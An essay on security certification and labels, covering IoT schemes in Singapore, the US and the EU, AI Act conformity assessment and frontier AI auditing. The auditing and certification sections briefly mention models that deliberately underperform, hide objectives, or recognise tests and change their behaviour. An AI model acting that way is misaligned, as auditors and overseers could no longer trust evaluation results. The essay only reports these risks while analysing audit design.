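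Suppose testers would find a serious flaw in 30% of uncertified products, and certification reduced this to 20%. A study would need about 290 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a Common Criteria evaluation costs $200,000, certifying one group would cost $58 million, which is probably too much. A study of Cyber Essentials would be far cheaper, and testers would attack organisations' systems, with permission, instead of products. DSIT puts the average cost to a small organisation at £4,741, including the work needed to meet the requirements, so certifying 290 organisations would cost about £1.4 million.

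A study that measured insurance claims would have to be much larger, because claims are rare. If 2% of organisations made a claim each year and certification halved this, researchers would need about 2,300 organisations in each group. DSIT's evaluators considered measuring organisations before and after certification, but chose to compare certified and uncertified ones because it was quicker and the scheme had already been running for years. A before-and-after study would remove the effect of fixed differences between organisations, but researchers could mistake a general change in the number of attacks for an effect of the certificate.

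A government that plans to make a mark compulsory could introduce the requirement in stages. It could choose at random which types of product have to comply first, and researchers could test products of every type just before the rest have to follow. This would require many types, because all products of one type, such as cameras, might improve at once for reasons unrelated to the mark. But every maker would eventually face the same rules, and the government could learn whether they worked before extending them to everyone.

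## Security labels for connected devices and consumer software

Governments have introduced security labels without waiting for trials of this kind. Singapore has labelled connected devices since 2020, the United States adopted rules for its own label in 2024, and the European Union will soon ban the sale of products that don't meet its security requirements. What a buyer can learn from these schemes depends on what was checked and how much of the result appears on the box.

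### Singapore's four levels

Singapore's label covers consumer devices such as cameras, door locks and printers. It has up to four asterisks, one for each level, as The Straits Times' *Four levels of rating* (2020) explains. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025) sets the requirements for each level, and the agency's *CLS(IoT) Updates* gives the application fees in Singapore dollars:

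| Level | What the maker must show | What the laboratory does | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No shared default password, a way to report flaws, and software updates | Reviews the maker's evidence | 57 |
| 2 | Every mandatory requirement of EN 303 645, a European standard for consumer devices | Reviews the maker's evidence | 142 |
| 3 | Level 2, plus a secure development process | Also scans the software with automated tools | 633 |
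| 4 | Level 3, plus resistance to common attacks | Also attacks the device | 2,347 |

The agency describes Levels 1 and 2 as declarations by the maker, but they are stricter than ordinary self-declaration. Since April 2025 an approved laboratory has had to review the maker's evidence, such as screenshots and descriptions of procedures, before the agency reviews it. Nobody has to test the device, however, so a maker could accurately describe a well-designed password system and still ship it with a bug.

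At Level 3, the laboratory scans the device's built-in software and any accompanying phone app for common coding errors, malware, passwords written into the code, and components with known vulnerabilities. The maker must fix each real problem or justify leaving it. The work takes about three to five working days, including the report.

The Level 4 test takes up to 15 working days, and the laboratory must spend at least four of them on attacks of its own choosing. The device passes if the laboratory finds no critical or significant vulnerability. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore states that the test aims to show resistance only to attacks by a "basic attacker". Laboratories can normally skip advanced hardware attacks, so they would probably miss a weakness like EUCLEAK. That limit is reasonable for a smart light bulb, because few people would spend two years trying to break one.

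The maker supplies the devices for this test, so the test can't show whether customers receive the same version. The agency keeps one Level 4 unit, which it can examine if somebody later reports a flaw.

By mid-February 2026, 870 products had Singapore's cybersecurity label, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026). Some of their makers had little choice, because every home router sold in Singapore must meet Level 1. The government also tracks consumers' awareness of the label and whether products are moving to higher levels, according to Cybersecurity Magazine. These figures help measure the scheme's reach, but not whether attackers break into labelled devices less often than others.

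There is some evidence that Level 1's requirements are too weak. In 2025 an international operation found that attackers had infected over 2,700 devices in Singapore, including routers, and added them to a botnet (a network of hijacked devices that criminals use to attack other systems). The ministry did not report how many had labels, but it concluded that Level 1 does not protect routers well enough against attacks on their encryption, login systems or stored data. It plans to require Level 2 for home routers by the end of 2027.

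Three countries recognise Singapore's label: Germany from Level 2, and Finland and South Korea from Level 3. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, Finland starts at Level 3 because its own label requires independent laboratory tests, which Singapore requires only from that level. South Korea treats Levels 3 and 4 as equivalent to the middle of its three grades, even though Level 4 requires a harder test.

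A wider agreement may follow. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative (GCLI)* (November 2026) announced that the Commission had joined Singapore and ten other countries in a group that plans a forum for cooperation on labels. The United States is not listed as a member.

### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The American label, the Cyber Trust Mark, has no grades. Shoppers can scan a code beside it for details about the product. When the FCC proposed the label, it said the details would include the guaranteed minimum support period and whether security updates install automatically.

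The FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) applies the label to a whole product, including any app or cloud service that the device needs for more than its basic functions. Collins (2026), in *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark*, interviewed an ioXt director, who confirmed that independent laboratories will test all of these parts. Covering the whole product is a good choice because a thief who gets into a camera owner's account can watch the video without touching the camera.

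The rules exclude medical devices and vehicles, which other agencies regulate, and also wired devices. A camera that connects only by cable can't get the mark however secure it is, so shoppers may wrongly assume it is insecure. The FCC judged this risk acceptable, partly because many wireless products will also lack the mark at first.

In December 2024 the FCC conditionally approved 11 organisations as label administrators and chose UL Solutions, the commercial successor to Underwriters Laboratories, to lead the programme. In June 2025 it paused the programme because UL Solutions was part of a joint venture with a Chinese firm, Broadband Breakfast reports. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, also ordered a review of other administrators' possible ties to China, including test sites there.

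In Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program*, Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, objects that the FCC could simply require UL Solutions to test products outside China. She argues that using the company's existing laboratories was the fastest way to get safer devices into homes. The FCC's concern was legitimate, because a laboratory can learn about a product's flaws before anyone fixes them. Neuberger's solution would have addressed where the tests took place, but not the joint venture.

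UL Solutions withdrew as lead administrator on 19 December 2025. It said it had delivered much of the groundwork and mentioned unspecified "other considerations". In April 2026 the FCC chose ioXt Alliance as the new lead administrator, in line with what it called a greater emphasis on national security (FCC, 2026).

No product carries the mark yet, because several steps have to happen in order. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026) sets out most of them:

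1. The FCC adopts the security standards and test procedures.
2. Administrators obtain accreditation for the label, for which they have six months from the date the standards take effect.
3. Each administrator signs an agreement on using the trademark and shows that it meets the remaining conditions, such as having a plan for its own cybersecurity risks.
4. The FCC gives the administrator full approval, and makers can then apply.

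The FCC has not yet finished the first step, and Collins gives a forecast of late 2027 for labelled products in shops. To meet that, the FCC will have to adopt the standards by about spring 2027 if administrators take their full six months.

The programme also creates a potential conflict of interest. It has no government funding, so the administrators share the lead administrator's costs. The lead administrator, ioXt, recommends standards and tests, but it is also conditionally approved as an administrator and could later certify products against them. A body in that position might favour tests that attract customers. The FCC has the final say on the standards, which limits this risk as long as its staff examine the recommendations closely.

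### NIST's criteria for consumer software

The American label covers an app that comes with a camera, but not one sold on its own. A presidential order of May 2021 had told NIST to develop labelling criteria for consumer software as well as connected devices, and NIST published them in February 2022.

NIST's software criteria consist mainly of statements that the provider would make about its product. The provider would say who is making the claims, which software they cover and how long security updates will continue. It would also make claims about its development process and the program itself, for example that the code contains no built-in passwords. NIST recommended a single pass-or-fail label with a link to more detail, but left it to another organisation to run the scheme.

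The FCC became that organisation for devices, and its rules use NIST's definition of a product. No federal agency has done the same for software sold on its own. One obstacle is that the FCC based its programme on its power to control radio interference, so the label covers only devices that deliberately emit radio waves. This excludes password managers, although a flaw in one could do far more harm than a flaw in a smart plug.

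### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers both devices and software, including programs sold separately. From 11 December 2027, makers must meet its security requirements before they can put the CE mark on a new product and sell it in the EU. A product must go on sale with secure default settings, a way to receive security updates, and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. The maker must also keep a list of the product's software components and fix vulnerabilities without delay.

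How a maker shows this depends on the type of product. Under the act as adopted in 2024, there are four groups:

| Group | Examples | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Photo editors, games, smart speakers without an assistant | The maker's own |
| Important, class I | Routers, browsers, password managers, home security cameras, baby monitors | The maker's own if it fully applies the relevant EU standards, otherwise outside |
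| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion detection systems | Outside |
| Critical | Smart cards, smart meter gateways | Outside, with an EU certificate if the Commission requires one |

As an exception, makers of open-source software in either "important" class may assess it themselves if they publish the technical documentation. This makes some sense, because outsiders can then check the makers' claims, although nobody is required to.

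A baby monitor could therefore carry the CE mark without any outside examination, even though the law classes it as important. The maker still takes a legal risk if it makes a false declaration. Breaking the main requirements can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. How well this works will depend on whether national authorities test products on sale.

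Makers must provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. The support period should be longer for products that people can be expected to use for more than five years, such as a router that lasts eight. Makers must tell buyers the month and year support will end.

In December 2026, most of these duties are still a year away. The main one already in force, since 11 September 2026, requires makers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Makers must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller report within 72 hours. This also applies to products they sold before the law existed, such as a five-year-old camera.

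A CE mark in a shop today therefore does not mean that a product meets the act. For wireless devices that connect to the internet, it does cover some basic security, which separate EU rules on radio equipment have required since August 2025. The mark also covers electrical safety and many other things, and will cover certain AI systems under the EU AI Act, so a buyer can't tell from the mark alone which rules a product has met.

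### Grades or a single threshold

If a label has a single threshold, a maker whose product already passes can't earn a better label by improving it further. Grades give that maker a higher level to aim for, and they let a government raise its minimum without creating a new scheme, as Singapore is doing for routers. A single threshold is simpler, and experiments can test how well shoppers understand each design.

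Singapore's grades are also hard to interpret because they combine which security requirements a product meets with how rigorously it was tested. Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 means meeting more requirements, but moving from Level 3 to Level 4 mostly means passing a harder test. Two equally secure cameras can have different numbers of asterisks because only one maker paid for the attack test. A clearer label could show separately which requirements a product meets and who checked them.

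### Voluntary or compulsory

The FCC chose a voluntary label because it expected willing makers to cooperate and the programme to reach the market sooner, though it accepted that this might limit adoption at first. The programme has been delayed, and the first American labels may appear at about the same time as the EU's compulsory rules take full effect. The dispute over UL Solutions caused much of the delay, so the delay is weak evidence against voluntary labels in general.

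Makers may also hesitate to join. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* points out that the FCC declined to protect participants from lawsuits, so a company that advertises its security with the mark could face claims after a breach. The risk of being sued gives makers a reason to keep their products secure, but a cautious company could avoid that risk by not applying.

Botnets are the best argument for making security marks compulsory. The owner of an infected router may notice nothing while criminals use it to attack a hospital, so even a fully informed buyer has little reason to pay for a safer one. A voluntary label can only help with harms that buyers care about. But a mark that every product must carry can't help buyers choose between products. Singapore's approach to routers seems the best answer, with a compulsory minimum and voluntary grades above it.

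### A fixed label or a live record

A printed label can't change when somebody finds a flaw or the maker stops issuing updates. Singapore limits the problem by tying the label's validity to the period of security support, up to three years. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore can also review or remove a label if a product turns out not to meet its declared requirements, but boxes already in shops will still show the label.

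The code on the American label links to an online record that can change after the sale. The FCC has not settled how it will keep these records trustworthy. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) lists the display of registry information, checks after sale and the handling of complaints among the matters open for comment. Another proposal would send every code to a government web address, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*. This should make counterfeits easier to spot, because a forger who prints a convincing label can't easily put a false record on a government site.

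A live record still needs recent evidence. The FCC's proposed three-year renewals would provide some, though a stakeholder committee recommended five years to reduce the burden on manufacturers. Under a five-year term, a shop could sell a camera in late 2032 with a label based on tests from early 2028. Three years is better, but the record would still need updating as soon as a serious flaw became public.

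Online records help only shoppers who look at them. The end date for security updates, which the EU will require makers to give, is useful even to people who never scan a code. It stays accurate, and it lets a shopper see that one camera will get fixes for two years longer than another.

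## How AI systems are certified

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, will also require the CE mark on AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or medical device, or because its use is on the act's list, which includes ranking job applicants, scoring people for loans, marking exams and recognising emotions from faces. A program that recommends films is in neither group, so its maker doesn't need the mark.

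### The requirements and who checks them

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) lists seven requirements that the EU AI Act places on a company selling a program for ranking job applicants. The company must look for ways the program could harm people and reduce those risks. It must also check the training data, document how the program works, make the program keep records, and tell employers what it can and cannot do. A person must be able to oversee the program. The program must be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level, which the act does not define numerically.

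The company also needs a quality management system, which means written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI. Article 43 of the act then determines who checks all this:

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, lending, education and most other uses on the list | The provider |
| Biometrics, including emotion recognition | The provider if it fully applies the relevant EU standards, otherwise an outside body |
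| AI in products that EU safety law already covers | Whoever assesses that type of product, often an outside body |

The maker of the hiring program therefore compares its own procedures and documents with the requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. No outsider has to examine the program before it goes on sale. According to the act's preamble, the law limits the role of outside certifiers at first because they still have little experience with AI. But this leaves companies to assess themselves in areas where victims may never notice a mistake, such as hiring, where rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down.

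An outside body reads the same documents and can see the data used for training and testing. If the provider's tests seem inadequate, the body runs its own, and as a last resort it can ask for access to the trained model. Its certificate lasts up to four years for uses on the list and five for AI in regulated products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described in the first assessment don't count as substantial, much as in the FDA's plans for medical devices.

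### The missing standards

The EU leaves much of the definition of "appropriate" accuracy to technical standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks that a standard accurately reflects the law before listing it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is listed, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. They can still show that the system falls short, but the provider no longer has to defend its choice of method.

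In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI standards. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. They then decided to skip the final vote on a draft if an earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. Comments from the consultation wait for the next version, so providers could for a while get legal protection by following a standard whose faults reviewers had already pointed out.

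The first of these standards to give a presumption of compliance took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers quality management in the provider's organisation, not how accurate a hiring program has to be. The rest were still in development that month. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was a draft open for comment in May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard.

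On 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request is reasonable because the committees that write the standards will decide much of what the law means in practice.

The EU postponed the rules partly because the standards were missing. The rules would have applied to uses on the list from August 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment also narrowed what counts as a safety component. An AI feature that only assists users or improves performance is no longer considered high-risk unless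 its failure could endanger health or safety.

The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that a listed system on sale before December 2027 has to comply only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid big changes, including ones that would make the system safer.

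The large models behind chatbots have separate rules and get no CE mark of their own. The Commission had not requested any standards for them by October 2026. It refers their developers to a code of practice, but following the code doesn't give them the presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

### A self-certification of an emotion-recognition system

In January 2026, Autischer and colleagues tried self-certification on a neural network for RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's facial expression. They used the AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, and assessed two of its six areas, reliability and fairness.

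Nobody was maintaining the original software, so the network first had to be rebuilt. It chose between anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 54% of the time, about twice as often as random guessing. The existing documents focused on accuracy, but technical tests showed that the network's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, compared with 25% for an even split between the four emotions. Its entropy, which is higher the more evenly the network divides its confidence, was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is ln 4, or about 1.39. A certifier who saw only the accuracy figure would not have known that the network barely preferred its chosen answer to the other three.

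Autischer and colleagues concluded that the network was not dependable, which may be too harsh, because its answers were right twice as often as its confidence indicated. The training method rewarded the right pattern of scores whatever their size, so the low confidence may partly reflect small scores. After the team redesigned the network and changed its training data, it was right 68% of the time and its confidence rose to 79%. They counted the higher confidence as an improvement, but it had gone from too low to too high, which is worse for anyone who uses it to decide which answers to double-check.

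The other problem was that the original data did not record people's age, race or gender, so nobody could have tested the network for fairness. Autischer and colleagues added this information with an automatic labelling tool. The improved network was right for nearly 70% of white faces and 62% of African-American ones. For people aged 70 and over, it was right only 46% of the time, compared with more than 68% for younger people.

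The network still passed the fairness assessment. Autischer and colleagues considered the racial gap acceptable. They left the age gap unfixed because they could find no more training data for older people, who are not the installation's main audience, and they accept that other uses would require a fix. These judgements are sensible for an art exhibition, but under the AI Act many providers will make similar ones about products they want to sell.

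A pass under the Fraunhofer catalogue has no legal force, because the catalogue is not one of the EU's standards. A company selling an emotion-recognition system could not rely on self-assessment while most of those standards are missing, because Article 43 of the AI Act would require an outside body to assess the system.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and AI Verify

Companies can now be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks, monitors its systems and corrects problems. It does not certify that any model is safe. For example, a developer might find that its chatbot occasionally gives dangerous medical advice, record the risk and have a manager accept it under the company's procedure. An auditor could find the procedure satisfactory even though the chatbot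 still gives that advice.

Autischer and colleagues stress that the certificate does not establish compliance with the AI Act either. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compared ten approaches to governing AI, from laws to consumer labels. It rated ISO/IEC 42001 as strong on assurance but gave it the lowest rating for impact.

Singapore's AI Verify tests models. The government launched it in 2022 and released the software for anyone to use in 2023. It covers 11 principles, including fairness, robustness and explainability, using technical tests and questions about the company's procedures. The original tests were for models that sort things into categories or predict numbers, and Singapore later added a separate tool for language models.

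A company runs Singapore's AI Verify tests itself and gets a report without a pass mark. The report might show that a lending model wrongly rejects 12% of women and 8% of men, but the company and its customers have to decide whether that gap is acceptable. Singapore does not promise that a tested system is safe or free of bias, so the report is harder to mistake for a guarantee than a seal would be. However, a company can run the tests badly or keep poor results to itself without any outsider knowing. In 2025 Singapore tried pairing companies with outside testers, which partly addresses this problem.

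### Auditing the developers of the most advanced models

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information examine the companies that develop the most capable AI. The auditors would examine whole companies because a model can do harm that a test of the public product would miss. For example, the developer may use a model internally before release, or thieves may steal it and remove its safeguards.

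The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Time | Access | What an auditor could conclude | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through the developer's interface, and some internal information | Tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to models' internals, plus safety documents, samples of training records and staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure | $1 million or more |
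| 3, high | Years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any part of the company | The company has done no secret training above an agreed size | Several million a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million a year |

Like the levels in Common Criteria, these levels indicate how thorough the scrutiny was, not how safe the system is, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

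At Level 1, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them. They would miss a dangerous ability that only skilled prompting brings out, or a system the company did not mention. At Level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests and look for models that deliberately underperform. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers use, because results from a substituted model would be worthless. Level 2 audits can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not well-organised fraud.

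Level 3 would catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues advise against relying on it when the stakes are very high and the company is expected to exploit every opportunity to cheat. Even with full access, an auditor could not certify that a model has no hidden objective, because methods for aligning AI would still have unknown weaknesses. Level 4 is for extreme cases such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

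Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered only Level 1 achievable. They expected Level 2 to become possible by mid-2026 with some investment, and Levels 3 and 4 perhaps during 2027.

They also want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true, for example because the company has changed the model. This suits AI better than a certificate with a fixed term of three or four years. Their rule on payment is less satisfactory. From Level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company must pay, but the company could still pay for audits at Levels 1 and 2, which developers are likely to get first. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a central fund and random assignment of auditors would be worth having from the start.

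### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut plans a programme that will give companies a legal reason to have their models checked. The legislature passed it twice in 2026, first in SB 5 and then in HB 5222, so sources name different bills for it. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the enacted text of HB 5222, repeals the earlier version. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) describes the checks in the earlier version as a way to ensure compliance with state AI and data privacy laws. HB 5222 instead refers to best practices for preventing injuries, property damage, privacy violations and other harms.

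The law takes effect on 1 October 2027. The state's Department of Consumer Protection will approve up to five independent verification organisations. Each applicant chooses the harms it wants to address, defines an acceptable level of risk for each, and proposes measurements and targets. An approved organisation can verify the models of developers who ask. It must reassess a model after any material change, including a change in training data or intended use, and suspend the verification if necessary.

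If a verified model injures someone or damages property and the victim sues, the developer can use the verification as evidence, provided it covered the harm in the claim. The developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. The verification does not help the developer in enforcement actions by the state.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach, announced that the state would set the safety goals and that verified products would earn a seal of approval. However, under the enacted text the verifiers propose the acceptable levels of risk, and the text does not mention a seal. The legislature's summary, the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), also differs slightly from the enacted text. It has the verifiers reporting to the attorney general instead of the consumer protection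 department.

Letting verifiers propose the targets makes use of expertise that a state agency lacks. It could also encourage them to compete for customers by offering easy targets, and the department would have to notice this when it reviews applications. The department can revoke a verifier's approval if a verified model causes the harm that verification was supposed to prevent and the verifier's methods were to blame. This threat is useful, but the department can act on it only after the harm has occurred.

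The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, at most 15 months after the pilot begins. By then the department should know how many developers took part, but probably not whether verified models cause fewer injuries. The pilot runs until March 2031, so a second evaluation near the end would be more informative.

### Whether to certify AI now

The argument for certifying AI now starts with Akerlof's market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Papakonstantinou and colleagues think this describes the market for AI. They cite a survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and covers only investors, but its results fit the theory.

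Asking developers to publish more about their systems may not solve this. A company that describes its model's weaknesses gives material to competitors and to lawyers who want to sue it, so it has a reason to say little. An independent certifier could examine the weaknesses in private and publish a verdict. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also fear that waiting would repeat the history of social media, where regulation came after much of the harm.

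One paper proposes a certificate with several tiers. The lowest would rest largely on evidence that many developers already have, and higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence that the system benefits the people it affects. None of the ten approaches the paper compares requires evidence of benefit. Such evidence would be valuable, but the same model might help students in one school and distract them in another, so the certificate would have to cover each use separately. That could become very expensive for a model that thousands of companies build into their products.

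Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that certifiers would only need to standardise and verify the test results, monitoring logs and incident records that leading developers already have, and could raise the requirements as measurement improves. They are responding to the objection that nobody yet knows how to measure what the certificate would promise, so certifiers would end up checking paperwork.

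This answers the worry about cost well but the worry about paperwork poorly. Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves warn that the most capable models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. A certifier can confirm that a company reported its results accurately, but accurate reporting doesn't make the results meaningful if the model detected the test. The emotion-recognition network's record was also accurate but left out the main problem.

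Another objection is that elected governments should set the rules. Papakonstantinou and colleagues agree that law has more authority but say that it often moves too slowly. The EU's delays with the AI Act support them up to a point, but those delays were partly due to a lack of agreed standards, which a private certifier would also need.

A certificate could also do harm by giving buyers false confidence. Papakonstantinou and colleagues admire how SOC 2 spread without any law requiring it, because large customers demanded it. The allegations against Delve show that such demand could lead to certificates that don't deserve buyers' trust. Brundage and colleagues also fear that audits could become "a checkbox exercise". They propose that every report state its scope, its level of assurance and the conditions under which it stays valid, and that a new body audit the auditors. The details in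 such a report would help a professional buyer, but a seal on an app would leave most of them out.

Supporters can fairly reply that if nothing is certified, buyers have only the developers' own claims. The best compromise is to certify narrow facts and leave out words like "trustworthy". Buyers would get accurate information, though less than they want. An auditor could already certify that a named version of a model refused 990 of 1,000 harmful requests in a specified test, or that the developer completed its own safety checks before release.

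## How consumers and users respond to marks

However accurate and narrow a certificate's claims are, its mark can make people safer only if they notice it, understand it and use it to choose a product. Their later behaviour also matters, because someone who buys a certified camera and then ignores its updates may be no safer than before.

A label changes what shoppers buy only if they notice it, understand it, and use it to choose, so losses at each step multiply. If half of the remaining shoppers are lost at each step, only one in eight buys differently. Most experiments show people the label and explain it, so they mainly measure whether people use it to choose.

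### Noticing a mark

Some of the best evidence on whether users notice marks comes from web browsers, because browser makers can change a mark for many users and observe the effect. For years, a company could buy an extended-validation certificate for its website. The issuer checked the company's legal identity, and browsers displayed the company's name beside the web address. A bank's customers were supposed to notice when the name was missing from a fake site, and leave.

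Google's Chrome team tested whether people relied on the name in the address bar by hiding it from some users. If people relied on it, some should have hesitated when it was missing. Thompson and colleagues reported in 2019 that most measures of behaviour did not change, and Chrome moved the name out of the address bar later that year. This is strong evidence because the users were visiting real websites for their own purposes. But a missing mark is harder to notice than one that is present, so a label on a box may have more effect.

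Users who noticed the name on a certificate could still be misled. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and got an extended-validation certificate for it. The certificate was accurate, but most people who saw the name would have thought of the large payments company Stripe.

### Understanding a mark

The padlock in a browser's address bar meant only that the connection was encrypted, so a fake bank's site could display it as easily as a real one's. In 2021 research by Google, only 11% of participants understood what the padlock meant. Chrome replaced it with a neutral settings icon in 2023.

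People can mistake a warning for a good feature. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, asked 130 Americans to define phrases from a proposed label for connected devices. Most people understood most of the phrases, but 60% got "no access control" wrong. The phrase means that the owner cannot control who uses the device, but almost all of those who got it wrong thought the manufacturer had no control over the device. "Identifiable" cloud storage means that the stored data can be linked to the user, but about half thought it meant that only they could log in and see their data.

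Labels for AI use vaguer words. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people in Switzerland about the Digital Trust Label, a mark for digital services that sorts 35 criteria under four headings. Eleven said the "security" heading covered what they had expected, but only two said so about "fair user interaction". Eight were satisfied with "reliability", which includes keeping the service running. Some participants noticed that the label did not measure how often an AI system gives the right answer. Other people could easily see "reliability" on a diagnostic tool and assume that its diagnoses are usually correct.

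*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that people understood verification seals for AI less well than other kinds of seal but wanted verification the most. This is awkward for certifiers because verification is also the hardest thing to provide for a trained model.

Asking people which label they like is a poor way to choose a design. In *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed 500 people four label designs for light bulbs, cameras and thermostats. At first, participants thought the labels with more information would help them most, but after using the labels to compare products, they moved towards designs that took less effort to read.

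### Choosing a device

In experiments, when people do look at a label and know what it means, it affects their choices. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, recruited 3,000 British adults online and excluded 82 who failed attention checks. Each participant made ten choices for each of two types of device, drawn from security cameras, smart TVs, thermostats and wearables such as fitness trackers. Each time, they could pick one of three versions or none. The versions differed in price, functions (standard or premium) and whether they had a label.

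The first type of label was a grade from A to G, like those on fridges. The second was Secured by Design, an existing British seal of approval. The third was an information label, which gave the date when security support would end and showed whether the device shared personal data with third parties. Each participant saw only one version of one label, alongside products with no label.

| Label | Odds of choosing the device, compared with no label | Share who would pick it over an identical device with no label | Perceived chance that it could be hacked |
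|---|---|---|---|
| Information label, good features, security icon | 5.5 | 85% | 49% |
| Information label, good features | 5.2 | 84% | 51% |
| Grade A | 3.6 | 78% | 43% |
| Seal of approval | 3.1 | 76% | 44% |
| Grade D | 2.2 | 69% | 58% |
| Information label, bad features | 2.1 | 68% | 55% |
| Grade G | 0.8 | 46% | 63% |

The shares in the third column are rough conversions of the odds. Premium functions multiplied the odds by about 12, a larger effect than any label had.

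Johnson and colleagues used the same choices to estimate willingness to pay, the most a buyer would give for a feature. Participants would pay about £48 extra for premium functions on a camera with a basic price of £100. The two information labels with good features were worth about as much as premium functions on every device except the TV. Other labels were worth on average 40% as much, or about £19 on a camera. A G grade reduced what people would pay by £3 to £12. People who already took more care over security did not respond more strongly to the labels, which is encouraging because careless buyers need the most help.

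Participants in this experiment did not have to spend any money. Emami-Naeini and colleagues tried to make the choices feel real by offering coupons for a forthcoming $60 smart speaker or smoke detector. Each row of a price list offered two coupons, such as $35 off a model with no security updates or $20 off one with automatic updates. Anyone who chose the second gave up a $15 larger discount to get the updates. The researchers said they would pick one row at random and honour the participant's choice, so participants had a reason to answer truthfully.

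Participants would pay about $12 more for automatic updates than for no updates, and about $13 more for a password than for no access control. These figures are relative to a privacy improvement that they valued at roughly nothing. They thought adding a second login step to the password was safer, but they would not pay more for it because they found it inconvenient.

Another 50 people compared three speakers that differed only in their labels. One label showed good practices on five points, such as updates and data sharing, and a second showed bad practices on all five. The third gave no information. People would pay $38 more for the speaker with the good label than for the one with the bad label, and $34 more than for the one with no information. They would pay $23 more for the speaker with no information than for the one with the bad label.

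These amounts are inconsistent. If the good label is worth $34 more than no information, and no information is worth $23 more than the bad label, the good label should be worth $57 more than the bad one, not $38. Part of the reason may be that the price list stopped at $45. The amounts seem to depend partly on how the researchers asked the question.

### Why shops may be different

Both experiments probably overstate how much labels affect what people buy in shops. Participants saw a few facts about each product, including the label, while a real product page also has a brand, photographs, reviews and a delivery date. The researchers also explained the labels, and Johnson and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, some of which tested whether they knew what the label meant. In the three-speaker comparison, Emami-Naeini and colleagues analysed only people who had correctly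 defined everything on the labels. An ordinary shopper may not notice a label or may not understand it.

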